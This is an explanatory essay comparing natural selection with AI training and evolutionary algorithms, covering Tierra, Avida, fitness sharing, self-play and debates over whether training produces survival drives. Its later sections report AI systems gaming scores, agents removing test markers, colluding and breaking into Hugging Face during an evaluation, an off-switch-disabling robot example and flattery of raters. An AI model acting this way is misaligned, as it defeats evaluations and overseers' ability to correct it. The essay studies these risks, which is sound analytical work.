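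The two processes also differ in what happens to a parameter that has no effect on the score. Gradient descent leaves it at its starting value unless the trainer has added another rule that changes it. Under the accept-or-reject rule, the parameter changes whenever the program keeps a mutant for other reasons. After 10,000 accepted mutations with a standard deviation of 0.01, it will typically have moved about 1 unit up or down. The average movement over many runs is zero in both cases, so the difference is visible in individual networks but not in the average.

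## Competition for scarce resources and against rivals

A network under ordinary gradient training has no rivals, but a policy in a population can usually spread only by displacing others. If a genetic algorithm has 100 places, each extra copy of one policy takes a place from another. Lewontin's example of bacteria growing in plentiful broth shows that selection doesn't need scarcity. But what is scarce, and why, affects whether the best policy takes over or several kinds persist.

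Places in a genetic algorithm's population are scarce because the programmer caps their number, but the cap doesn't change how well a policy scores. A policy that makes a robot walk 40 metres does so whether the population contains one copy of it or ninety, and it keeps its advantage over a policy that makes the robot walk 30 metres until that policy is gone.

When competitors use up a shared resource, the size of one competitor's advantage can depend on how common that competitor is. Suppose a flask holds enough sugar for its bacteria to multiply a hundredfold, and one strain doubles twice an hour while another doubles once. If nearly all the bacteria are slow, the sugar lasts 6.6 hours, and the ratio of fast to slow bacteria grows 100-fold. If nearly all are fast, the sugar lasts 3.3 hours, and the ratio grows only 10-fold. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* (2025) describes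 this effect in laboratory populations of closely related strains, and concludes that some of it should be expected wherever resources run out.

In this example the fast strain still wins, but more slowly. Two types can coexist stably only if each has the advantage when it is rare.

### Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which self-copying programs compete without anyone scoring them. Memory is their living space, and processor time, which determines how many instructions the computer carries out for each program, is their energy. Ray objected to simulations in which the programmer decides which organisms reproduce, because those organisms are "not free to invent their own fitness functions".

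He started each run with a single hand-written program of 80 instructions, in a memory with room for 60,000. The program measures its own length, reserves a block of memory, copies itself there, and sets the copy running. Random errors mutate the programs. When programs fill about 80 per cent of the memory, a routine called the reaper starts deleting them, oldest first, but programs whose instructions fail move towards the front of the queue.

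Ray still had some control over what selection favoured, through the way processor time was divided. If every program gets an equal slice, short programs finish copying themselves sooner and spread. Making each slice proportional to the program's length removes this advantage.

Parasites appeared within the first few million instructions of a typical Tierra run. Programs in Tierra find their own parts by searching for short marker patterns. In one case, a single mutation turned the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those 45. Its offspring had no copying routine, but they could reproduce by using a neighbour's, because Tierra allows programs to run each other's code, though not to overwrite it. The parasites did not harm their hosts directly, but competed with them for memory and were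 little more than half as long.

Parasites do well only while hosts are common. When hosts become scarce, most parasites are too far from a copying routine, so their instructions fail and the reaper deletes them. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in turn.

Some programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance to the parasites, and a parasite of 51 instructions overcame it. Other programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, captured the parasites' processor time to copy themselves and drove the parasites to extinction. The hyper-parasites' descendants could reproduce only next to similar programs, and cheats of 27 instructions then exploited that cooperation.

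Parasites can also preserve variety. Ray put hosts of 20 different lengths together without mutation, and only the eight shortest lengths remained after 30 million instructions. When he added one kind of parasite to the same community, 15 host lengths survived a run of similar duration, probably because parasites hold back whichever hosts are most common. One comparison can't establish this explanation, however.

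### The Avida experiment on complex features

According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida in 1993. Its programs also copy themselves, but they can get extra processor time by performing calculations. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to test how an ability that needs many instructions working together can evolve.

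Each population occupied a grid of 3,600 places. A newborn program landed at random in its parent's place or one of the eight places around it, and replaced whatever was there. Processor time was also limited, to an average of 30 instructions per program in each time step. Programs shared it in proportion to their length and their rewards.

The researchers rewarded nine logic functions. The simplest doubled a program's share of processor time, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two 32-bit strings and marks the positions where they agree. Because the total supply was fixed, the rewards only moved processor time between programs. A program that performed EQU ran 32 times as fast as an otherwise identical rival, but once all programs performed it, each again averaged 30 instructions.

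The ancestor had 50 instructions and could copy itself, but it performed none of the nine functions. No single mutation could give it even the simplest. Each run lasted about 16,000 of the ancestor's generations. The researchers then varied which functions earned a reward:

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and the simpler ones, less one or two | 360 | 124 (34%) |
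| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The second row covers all 36 ways of leaving out one or two of the eight simpler functions, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved at least once in every case, so no particular simpler function was essential. The drop from 46 to 34 per cent may be due to chance, which alone would produce a difference that large about 8 per cent of the time.

The last row shows that EQU needed some stepping stones. A lack of attempts doesn't explain why those populations failed, since they tried an average of 21.5 million genotypes, compared with 12.2 million in the first row. They faced the same difficulty as Hinton and Nowlan's non-learning organisms, because partial solutions brought no reward.

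In one successful population that Lenski and colleagues traced, EQU appeared after 111 steps at which a program differed from its parent. Of these steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it. The step just before EQU destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half, and only two programs ever had that genotype. Yet when the researchers reversed this mutation in the first program that performed EQU, it could no longer perform EQU. A rule that kept only improvements would have blocked this route.

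The first EQU program in that population had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Twenty-two of those 35 also served simpler functions. The last mutation therefore completed a structure that had mostly evolved through selection for other functions.

The researchers rewarded useful intermediate stages, which may have biased the experiment toward its result. They reply that evolutionary theory requires such stages, and that EQU never evolved without them. The reply is fair, but the experiment can't show how often natural environments, or the tasks engineers set, reward intermediate stages so generously.

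### Rewards that run out

In the 2003 experiment, the multiplier for a function stayed the same however many programs performed it. Chow, Wilke and colleagues, in *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms* (2004), instead gave each of the nine functions its own resource, which flowed into a shared pool at a constant rate. A program that performed a function used up some of that resource and left less for the next program. The population stayed at 3,000, and newborns replaced programs at random, regardless of their position on the grid.

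The number of coexisting species depended on how fast the resources flowed in. Programs reproduce asexually in Avida, so the researchers defined a species as a cluster of closely related programs. At the lowest inflow, the rewards didn't make up for the computation the functions required, and one species that lived on its basic allowance dominated. At intermediate inflows, up to six species coexisted. At the highest inflow, the resources were practically unlimited, and a single species dominated again, the one that copied itself fastest.

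The researchers also tested whether the species in one six-species community could recover from rarity, and all of them could. When few programs use a resource, it builds up, so the next program to use it earns more. Of the nine resources, one species used only one and another used five, but every species took the largest share of at least one resource.

Both Avida experiments limited the number of places, so this limit alone doesn't produce coexistence. The difference was that in the 2004 experiment, a way of getting processor time yielded less when it became common.

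### Neural agents without a fitness function

Recent systems apply the same idea to neural networks. In the predator–prey world of *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026), each agent's network has eleven inputs and five outputs. Agents reproduce asexually once they are old enough and have enough energy, so selection depends on which agents survive and gather that energy, without a program ranking them.

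The agents evolved without an explicit score, but the designers did use one to choose the settings of the world. A genetic algorithm searched for settings that kept agents alive, scoring each world by the sum of the cubed lifetimes of all its agents. Cubing favours long lives, since one agent that lives 20 steps counts as much as eight that live 10.

*Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) has 10,000 places, each with room for one cell that has its own network. Cells gain or lose energy by feeding, moving, fighting and reproducing. An empty place can also receive a clone if the genome stored there closely resembles those of exactly three living neighbours. This rule favours some arrangements of cells over others, so the programmer still influences which cells reproduce even when there is no score.

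Networks can also compete for territory without one of them winning it outright. In *Evolving Many Worlds* (2026), several networks may propose changes to the same square of a grid, and the square changes by a weighted average of their proposals. If two networks have strengths of 2 and 1 there, their weights are about 73 and 27 per cent. A background process also adds random changes, so a network that stops defending its territory gradually loses it.

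It is less clear how complex agents in such systems can become. Sharma (2026), in *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, placed agents in a simulation of chemicals that react and spread. The agents kept evolving after she removed the fitness function, but their bodies soon stopped becoming more complex. Letting them alter their surroundings by secreting chemicals did not raise this limit. Complexity grew again only after she replaced the genome with one that encodes patterns and protected new species while they developed. In this system, further growth in complexity therefore depended on both competition and a genome in which mutations could produce more complex bodies.

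### Niches and archives

An engineer who wants variety can build the effect of a depleted resource into the score. In fitness sharing, similar individuals divide the value of what they have found. Suppose a population of ten has eight members on a peak worth 10 and two on a peak worth 4:

| Members on the higher and lower peaks | Shared score, higher peak | Shared score, lower peak |
|---|---|---|
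| 8 and 2 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 7 and 3 | 1.43 | 1.33 |

With eight members on the higher peak and two on the lower, selection favours the lower peak. With seven and three, it slightly favours the higher one. The population therefore settles near seven and three, roughly in proportion to the values of the peaks. Takeover time no longer applies, because the best variant stops spreading before it fills the population. The drawback is that about three of the ten members keep searching around a solution already known to be worse.

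In explicit sharing, the programmer decides which individuals count as similar by choosing a formula that measures the distance between them, for instance by comparing their network structures. In implicit sharing, individuals compete for the same rewards, as the species in Avida did, so no distance formula is necessary.

Algorithms such as MAP-Elites keep an archive in which policies compete only with others that behave similarly. The programmer divides possible behaviour into cells, for instance by how many legs a robot uses, and each cell holds only the best policy found so far. The program picks a parent from the archive at random, regardless of score, and mutates it. The offspring enters the cell that matches its behaviour if that cell is empty or its occupant scores lower. A robot that hops 15 metres on three legs can replace another three-legged hopper that covers 12 metres, even if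 every four-legged robot in the archive walks further. All the selection pressure therefore comes from competition within cells.

MAP-Elites protects unusual solutions that may lead to better ones, but it also protects solutions that are merely bad. Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, tested it on networks that recognise handwritten digits, with cells defined by accuracy on odd and even digits. The archive always kept networks that were poor at both, because better networks belonged to other cells and did not compete with them.

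### Merged models that compete for training examples

Abrantes and colleagues' own method, M2N2, treats each training example as a limited resource. Models that solve the same example share the credit for it. A model's fitness is

Σ *s*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / *z*ⱼ^α

where *s*ⱼ is the model's score on example *j*, *z*ⱼ is the total score of all models on it, *c*ⱼ is the credit available, and α sets the strength of competition. A tiny constant prevents division by zero.

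Suppose models A, B and C each solve the same three examples, D solves only a fourth, and each example carries one unit of credit:

| Strength of competition, α | Fitness of A, B and C | Fitness of D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1 |

Without competition, D looks like the worst model and is removed first, although it is the only one that solves the fourth example. When α is 1, the models split all the available credit, and D is as fit as the others. When α is 2, crowding reduces the total credit, so D is the fittest.

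D is useful because M2N2 creates new models by merging old ones. It picks the first parent by fitness and is more likely to pick a second parent that does well where the first does badly. It then cuts both lists of parameters at a random point and blends the two parents in different proportions on either side. The child enters the archive if it beats the worst model there.

The digit networks provide the clearest evidence that competition helps. Starting from random parameters, M2N2 reached clearly higher accuracy than MAP-Elites or a genetic algorithm, though all three used the same kinds of mutation and merging. Choosing complementary parents made little difference in this test. Weaker competition gave faster early progress but a worse final result. The genetic algorithm converged prematurely, losing variety quickly.

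Abrantes and colleagues also merged two language models, one specialised in school mathematics and the other in shopping on a simulated website. Each search evaluated 1,000 merged models, and the scores below for the four methods are averages over three runs:

| Model or method | Mathematics | Shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Shopping specialist | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
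| CMA-ES | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |
| Genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
| MAP-Elites | 36.7 | 83.6 | 60.1 |
| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |

M2N2 has the best average, but its merged model lost almost half of the specialist's score in mathematics. Competition's contribution is uncertain, because two other features might account for much of M2N2's 3.4-point lead over the genetic algorithm. Its average fell by 0.5 points without the choice of complementary parents and by 2.3 points without the movable cut.

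### Cycling without progress

In fitness sharing, a policy's fitness falls as similar policies become more common. This is a form of frequency-dependent fitness, in which a variant's fitness depends on which other variants are present and how common they are. Parasites can also make fitness frequency-dependent. In the Avida experiments of *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, a parasite infects a host by performing the same logic function that the host uses to gather resources, and then takes some of the host's processor time. A function that many hosts use therefore gives parasites many targets.

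In games, the dependence can be stronger, because a strategy may beat one rival and lose to another. Suppose a population consists of 60 per cent rock players, 30 per cent scissors and 10 per cent paper, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. Paper averages 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 points, rock 0.2 and scissors −0.5. Paper spreads fastest until it is common enough for scissors to do well. Scissors then spreads until it is common enough for rock to do well, and the cycle starts again.

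In rock-paper-scissors, the population's average score is always zero because every win is another player's loss. Selection keeps changing which strategy is common, but after a full cycle the players are no better than before. Under the replicator equation, the cycle repeats exactly. The three strategies' scores add up to zero, so the logarithms of their shares have a constant sum, and no share can fall to zero. In a finite population, chance can eliminate a strategy. If scissors disappears, paper beats rock and takes over for good.

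Self-play trains a policy against itself or its earlier versions, and it can cycle through the same strategies. Suppose each new agent trains only against the previous one and learns to beat it 76 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a 200-point lead in the Elo rating system used in chess. If the first agent's strategy is like rock, the second's will be like paper, the third's like scissors and the fourth's like rock again. The fourth agent will win half its games against the first, because they play the same strategy, but adding up the leads puts it 600 points ahead, which predicts that it will win 97 per cent.

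An agent's rating can also stay flat while its ability rises. If all the agents improve at the same speed, each keeps winning half its games. In biology, the idea that species must keep adapting just to keep up is called the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Researchers can't tell from results against current rivals whether general ability is rising. To measure that, they need a fixed set of opponents that took no part in the training.

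### Leagues of past opponents

One response to cycling is to train new agents against earlier ones as well as the latest. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent trained only against the latest champion learns whatever beats it, so paper replaces rock and scissors then replaces paper. But an agent trained against both rock and paper does best by playing paper again, since paper beats rock and draws with itself. Scissors becomes the better choice only after paper has been champion three times in a row.

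If the agents keep responding to the whole history in this way, they still change strategy, but less and less often. The history approaches an equal mix of the three strategies, which no opponent can exploit. In this game, the collection of agents improves even though each single agent is still easy to beat. In more complicated games, one policy may be able to handle many kinds of opponent.

The best-known example is AlphaStar, a program for StarCraft II. In 2019, Google DeepMind trained it in a league that included frozen copies of earlier agents and exploiters, which were agents trained to find weaknesses in the others. A main agent could not do well by beating only the latest strategy, because it also faced old strategies and any new ones the exploiters found to defeat it.

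*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler version with programs written by a language model. The programs, called warriors, compete in Core War, a 1984 game in which they share one simulated memory and try to make each other crash. A warrior can overwrite another's code, copy itself to many places, or search the memory for enemies.

Warriors compete for a fixed total amount of fitness. In a battle between two warriors, the program distributes two units of fitness evenly over time, splitting each portion equally among the warriors still running. If one crashes halfway through, it ends with 0.5 and the survivor with 1.5. A warrior's fitness therefore depends on its opponents, and it can raise its fitness both by surviving and by eliminating others.

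Kumar and colleagues first tried ordinary evolution against a single fixed opponent. They ran a separate search of 1,000 steps for each of 294 warriors written by people. The language model GPT-4.1 mini wrote the mutations, and a MAP-Elites archive stored the warriors. Of the human warriors, 96.3 per cent lost to or drew with at least one evolved warrior. But a typical evolved warrior beat or drew with only 27.9 per cent of them, having specialised against the opponent it trained on.

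They then ran the search in rounds. The winner of each round joined the list of opponents, and the next warrior had to defeat the whole list. The researchers did 96 runs, each starting from a different human warrior. They measured an evolved warrior's general ability separately, as the share of 317 human warriors it beat or tied in one-on-one matches.

Average general ability rose over the rounds. One selected evolved warrior beat or drew with 84.5 per cent of the human-made ones. The researchers counted groups of three in which each warrior beats the next, as in rock-paper-scissors. There were 77 per cent fewer such groups when the list held ten past opponents than when it held only the latest champion.

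However, even the warriors that faced only the latest champion became more general on average, so cycling and progress can occur together. In a real game, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, some skills help against almost every opponent. In Core War, for example, a warrior that runs many copies of its process is generally hard to kill because an opponent has to stop them all.

Variety within each round also helped. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the MAP-Elites archive with a single cell, so that all new warriors competed for one place, the search found worse warriors, especially in later rounds.

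Different runs slowly converged on similar behaviour. The warriors' results against the human programs became more alike, while their code stayed as varied as before. The trend was weak and showed up only in averages over many runs. Some slowing within each run follows from the design, because each new champion changes the task less than the one before. The second warrior on the list makes up half of the opposition when it is added, while the tenth makes up only a tenth.

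The past champions also don't adapt to each new warrior, whereas hosts and parasites in Tierra evolve at the same time. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many warriors evolve together as the next step. That would be closer to competition in nature, but it would again make progress hard to distinguish from cycling, since every opponent would be changing.

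## What fitness is, and who sets it

In nature, nothing computes a score before organisms reproduce, and the programs in Tierra also competed without one. The Core War warriors competed for points under a formula that researchers had written in advance. A genetic algorithm also uses scores, computing them first and then copying policies accordingly.

A score can therefore fail to measure what its designer wants. A programmer who wants robots that walk may score them by speed, and the fastest ones may not walk. Natural fitness can't be wrong in this way because it has no purpose outside itself. If beetles that steal food leave more offspring than beetles that find their own, stealing is fitter, and it doesn't exploit any flaw. A biologist may measure fitness badly, for example by counting eggs when most deaths come later, but that mistake doesn't change which beetles leave descendants.

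*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes systems where a fitness function expresses the researcher's goal, such as the distance a robot walks before it falls, from systems where programs compete for memory or processor time and nobody specifies an outcome. Many systems mix the two. In Avida, for example, programs copied themselves, but the researchers decided which logic functions earned extra processor time. *Embodied artificial evolution* describes populations of physical units, such as robots on another planet, that choose their own mates. Selection comes from their surroundings, either alone or combined with a user-defined task score. As *Self-Concern Across Scales* points out, designers also choose a simulation's parameters, so they influence the result even when they don't score it.

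### Selection by breeders

Artificial selection adds a breeder's purpose to ordinary reproduction. A dairy farmer decides which cows to breed, but the cows must also survive and conceive. In *The Resource Frame* (2026), Eric Drexler notes that dairy cattle give far more milk than their wild ancestors but need people to manage them. High yields would be a burden in the wild, but they spread on farms because farmers control mating and supply food and shelter.

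Darwin distinguished two kinds of selection by people, as Boudry and Friederich recount in *The Selfish Machine?*. In methodical selection, a breeder works towards a chosen result. In unconscious selection, people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without planning to. Training can involve both. A company that wants accurate answers may reward the answers its raters prefer, and unintentionally train the model to flatter those raters.

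Boudry and Friederich argue that Lewontin's conditions are a poor basis for predicting traits, because the conditions hold for wild animals and for both kinds of breeding. They are answering Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, who argued in 2023 that AI development meets the conditions and will therefore tend to produce selfish systems, as natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures. But the conditions also hold for obedient breeds of dog, whose breeders killed aggressive animals or kept them from mating. Boudry and Friederich think the important question is who controls reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates, while AI systems are still domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release. This doesn't make AI systems safe, since people also breed fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems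 for how well they kill.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think the comparison with breeding is too reassuring. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they argue that breeders selected for traits that didn't affect people's control over the animals. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could also make the systems better at deceiving people and escaping control.

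In breeding theory, selection on one trait also shifts any trait correlated with it. With exact copying, the second trait shifts by the selection intensity times the correlation, measured in that trait's standard deviations. This argument therefore depends on a negative correlation between capability and controllability. If the correlation is −0.3, a round of pairwise tournaments for capability raises capability by 0.56 standard deviations and lowers controllability by 0.17. If it is zero, controllability stays the same. The history of farm animals doesn't show what the correlation is among AI systems. Developers can also select for both traits at once, though capability then improves more slowly.

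The two sides also disagree about whether breeders need to understand what they are selecting. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people will be able to judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that dog breeders selected by outward traits for millennia without knowing genetics. Their success shows that selecting on behaviour can change behaviour, but not that tests will catch rare failures. If a model fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the flaw. A dangerous dog is a single animal, but every copy of the model would have the flaw, so ten million tasks across all copies would produce about 100 failures.

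The degree of human control can also change. Müller and colleagues contrast a "breeder" setting, in which people control reproduction, with an open "ecosystem". Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but want measurable thresholds, so that regulators can tell when an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls.

### Exploited scores

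Suppose a program gives each robot one point for every metre its head moves forward. Three robots walk, and the fourth is a 40-metre tower that falls over. The program selects robots by rank, as in the earlier example of four walking robots.

| Robot | Score | Metres walked | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow walker | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Medium walker | 20 | 20 | 0.67 |
| Fast walker | 30 | 30 | 1.33 |
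| Tower | 40 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean | 25 | 15 | 1 |

After one round, the mean score rises to 33.3, while the mean distance walked falls to 13.3. If selection continues without mutation, every robot is eventually a tower that scores 40 and doesn't walk. Lo and Zhao's theorem about a wrong target describes a similar outcome for learning agents.

Offspring inherit an exploit, unlike a lucky score. The tower scores 40 in every trial and passes on its height. Averaging several trials reduces the effect of luck, but it only makes the tower's selection more certain.

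The tower resembles a real case in Lehman and colleagues' collection. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but the creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over. Some added a somersault to travel further. To prevent this, Sims had to let each creature's initial energy run out before measuring its speed.

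GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software, scored each candidate by the number of tests it passed. When researchers gave it a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which counted as in order. In another experiment, one candidate deleted the files that contained the correct answers. The scoring code then gave perfect marks to that candidate and every other candidate, although they were still broken, so selection could no longer favor one over another.

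Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to study how self-copying programs resist harmful mutations, without letting the programs evolve to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, his system tested the mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed constant at first but later began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

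Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The programs began performing the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster afterwards. He solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the main population and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors. This worked because he was measuring the programs' behaviour in their normal environment instead of in a separate test.

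Lehman and colleagues collected stories because they were surprising, and chose 32 from 90 submissions, so the stories don't show how often such failures occur. But they show that researchers can often correct the problem once they notice it. For example, GenProg produced working repairs after its users changed the scoring or banned certain behaviour.

In these experiments, the exploits arose through mutation, without any understanding of the scoring. Agents built on language models can examine the scorer directly, as the Darwin Gödel Machine agent did in 2025 when it removed a test's detection markers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more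 than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

This was an attack on an evaluation, and evaluations normally leave a model's parameters unchanged. Selection during the test therefore probably can't explain it, and the tendency to investigate the scorer must have been there beforehand. We can't tell from the incident alone whether training had rewarded similar behaviour.

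### Does training produce a drive to survive?

Drexler argues that training doesn't produce a survival drive by default. He published the first version in November 2025 as *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* and revised it in January 2026. The argument has four premises:

1. What a process selects for determines which features persist.
2. Natural selection acts on whole organisms. An organism that doesn't survive to reproduce passes nothing on, so self-preservation comes before every other ability.
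3. Machine learning selects parameters, designs, training procedures and data according to how well the resulting system performs tasks.
4. The system's own persistence is not part of that score.

He concludes that a drive to survive is fundamental to animals but not to AI systems. He accepts that AI systems can pursue goals and even protect themselves. He calls this "contingent agency" because it depends on particular data, designs or training methods, and thinks developers can therefore reduce it.

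The third premise fairly describes how developers work. Drexler adds that gradient descent learns even from failed intermediate states, while an organism that fails contributes nothing. This difference affects how efficiently training raises the score but not what the score measures, so it doesn't support his conclusion.

The first premise is too strong, because selection also preserves features that happen to accompany the ones it favours. Training can favour survival even if survival is not part of the score, as long as surviving helps with the task.

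For example, a robot earns one point for each cup of coffee it delivers and has time for ten. Before each cup, there is a 20 per cent chance that someone switches it off for the day, so it delivers 3.6 cups on average. If it first disables the switch, which takes as long as delivering one cup, it delivers nine. Training on this reward favours disabling the switch, although the reward counts only cups. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell making the same point: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." The designer can reverse the incentive by giving full credit for cups that the robot couldn't deliver because someone switched it off. The robot then earns ten points if it leaves the switch alone and nine if it disables it.

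Drexler replies that rewards in reinforcement learning change parameters but don't add up to something the system values. Training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all. Likewise, the coffee robot gets no reward for being switched on again tomorrow. This reply is reasonable, but it only rules out a general desire to exist. The robot would still disable the switch during its shift, which is the behaviour its owner would worry about.

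Another objection, raised by a reader of Boudry's essay, is that the distinction matters less as tasks get longer. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) measured tasks by how long they take skilled people, and found that the length of task that models could complete half the time had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that a system able to complete long tasks must keep steering towards an outcome when obstacles appear, which is a kind of wanting if one judges by behaviour. An attempt to switch the system off is one such obstacle.

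Drexler answers that arguments for self-preservation as a means to other ends apply only to systems that act on long-term goals of their own. People can divide a large project among AI systems with limited tasks, with some proposing plans and others carrying out the plans that people choose. He also says that his opponents have the harder case to prove, because they must show that every sufficiently capable system is dangerous, while he needs only one safe way to build them. Showing that a safer design exists counts against the claim that danger is inevitable, but it doesn't establish his main conclusion, which is about what current training produces by default.

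A model can also learn survival-seeking patterns through imitation, even if survival doesn't help with any task. It learns to predict text by people who fear death and plan for the future. To predict that text well, it must reproduce their reasoning, so training to reduce prediction error directly rewards learning how someone who wants to survive would act. Drexler accepts this, but says that such patterns appear only in some contexts and are easier to change than an animal's drives. He may be right, but that depends on how models generalise, which can't be determined from the difference between training and evolution alone. Even a pattern that appears only when a model expects to be replaced would cause trouble in that context.

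Boudry makes a related reply about deception. If a moth's wings mislead predators, the genes for those wings become more common. A deployed language model gains no such benefit from deceiving people, so he considers its deception only an appearance. He accepts that even the appearance may be worrying. A person who acts on a model's false statement suffers the same harm whether or not the model benefits.

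### The argument from human evolution

A different argument uses evolution to predict that training will produce unintended goals. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet the minds it produced pursue many other things. People enjoy ice cream and music, and many who could afford a large family choose to have few children or none. Gradient training also changes a system according to a score, so it may produce a system that pursues things that accompanied a high score in training but no longer do afterwards. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, are well-known proponents of this argument.

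The main objection is that training resembles a person's childhood rather than human evolution. CuriousApe11 (2023), in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, points out that natural selection shaped the brain's structure, starting connections and learning rules. Engineers choose the equivalents for a neural network, and gradient descent then does the learning. On this view, evolution resembles the engineers' search for a good design. People come to like ice cream because eating it produces a reward in the brain, which is a much closer link between reward and goal than the one between reproduction and a liking for music.

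In a reply on the same page, the researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that evolution mostly produced a learning algorithm. He notes that others, including the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, give lifetime learning a smaller role. If genes specify much of what people want, selection shaped human goals more directly, and the original comparison is stronger.

A weaker form of the argument still holds even if lifetime learning is the better comparison. Byrnes points out that a policy trained on a reward need not have that reward as its goal, or contain any representation of it. Suppose parents praise a child for reading. The child may come to love books, or praise, or being thought clever, and all three lead to reading while the parents are watching. Learning may keep goals closer to the reward than evolution kept them to fitness, but the goals and the reward can still differ.

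Charlie Steiner, in another reply, adds that future systems may do much of their learning after training. Training would then be more like evolution, because it would shape how a system learns as well as how it behaves. Evolution similarly produced faster learners in Midler and Pan Vazquez's experiments.

Humans are also a disputable example of failure. Most people want children and care about their relatives, and the human population has grown from a small one to more than eight billion. Low birth rates are recent, so selection has had little time to respond to them. Natural fitness also has no outside purpose, so people did not abandon a goal of reproduction that someone had set for them.

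The argument doesn't need such a purpose, only a process that favours one thing and produces minds that pursue another. Someone who forgoes children for music is an example, whatever happens to the world's population. But humans are a single example, so it is reasonable to say only that training may go the same way. Dogs are evidence that selection can produce the intended disposition, since people bred them to be docile and many breeds are. Breeders could watch each generation and respond to what they saw, and developers can do the same, provided that their tests cover the situations that matter.

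Another objection is that a gradient carries more information than survival does, because it assigns credit to each parameter separately, so training should find behaviour that fits the score much more precisely. But we can't tell from a more precise fit which motive produced the behaviour.

In a toy policy, parameter *a* represents concern for doing the task well, and *b* represents concern for pleasing the grader. During training, both produce the same helpful behaviour, with strength *a* + *b*. The error is the squared difference between this strength and a target of 1. Its slope is always the same for both parameters, so if *a* starts at 0.2 and *b* at 0, gradient descent raises each by 0.4 and stops with *a* at 0.6 and *b* at 0.4. Swapping the starting values swaps the final ones. Both policies have zero error, but if *b* has no effect when nobody is grading, the first policy's helpfulness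 then drops to 0.6 and the second's to 0.4.

The gradient contained exact information about both parameters, but the training examples favoured neither. Developers can add examples in which pleasing the grader and doing the task require different behaviour, and the gradient would then distinguish the two motives. This is an advantage over natural selection, where nobody could add such examples on purpose, but it applies only to conflicts between motives that developers think to test.

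### From a good score to a motive

Gradient descent moves from the current parameters to others nearby, so training may not reach a high-scoring policy if the policies in between score no better than the current one. People often overlook this when they argue that training will produce a policy with a certain motive because such a policy would score well.

In the Avida experiment, the logic function EQU gave organisms a large advantage, but it never evolved when simpler functions brought no reward. The size of the advantage was therefore not enough to predict whether EQU would evolve.

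Reinforcement learning has a similar limit, because it can reinforce only behaviour that the policy produces. Suppose a motive would lead to a well-rewarded action, but the current policy takes that action once in a million attempts. The action then has about a 10 per cent chance of occurring in 100,000 attempts. Even when a rare action occurs, the ordinary policy gradient is slow to make it common, as the earlier two-action example showed.

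Learning from human text can make such behaviour common before any reward arrives. A model that has read many accounts of people who protect themselves or flatter their superiors may already act this way once in a hundred attempts, and rewards can then strengthen the behaviour quickly. An unfamiliar motive, with no examples in the text, does not start with this advantage.

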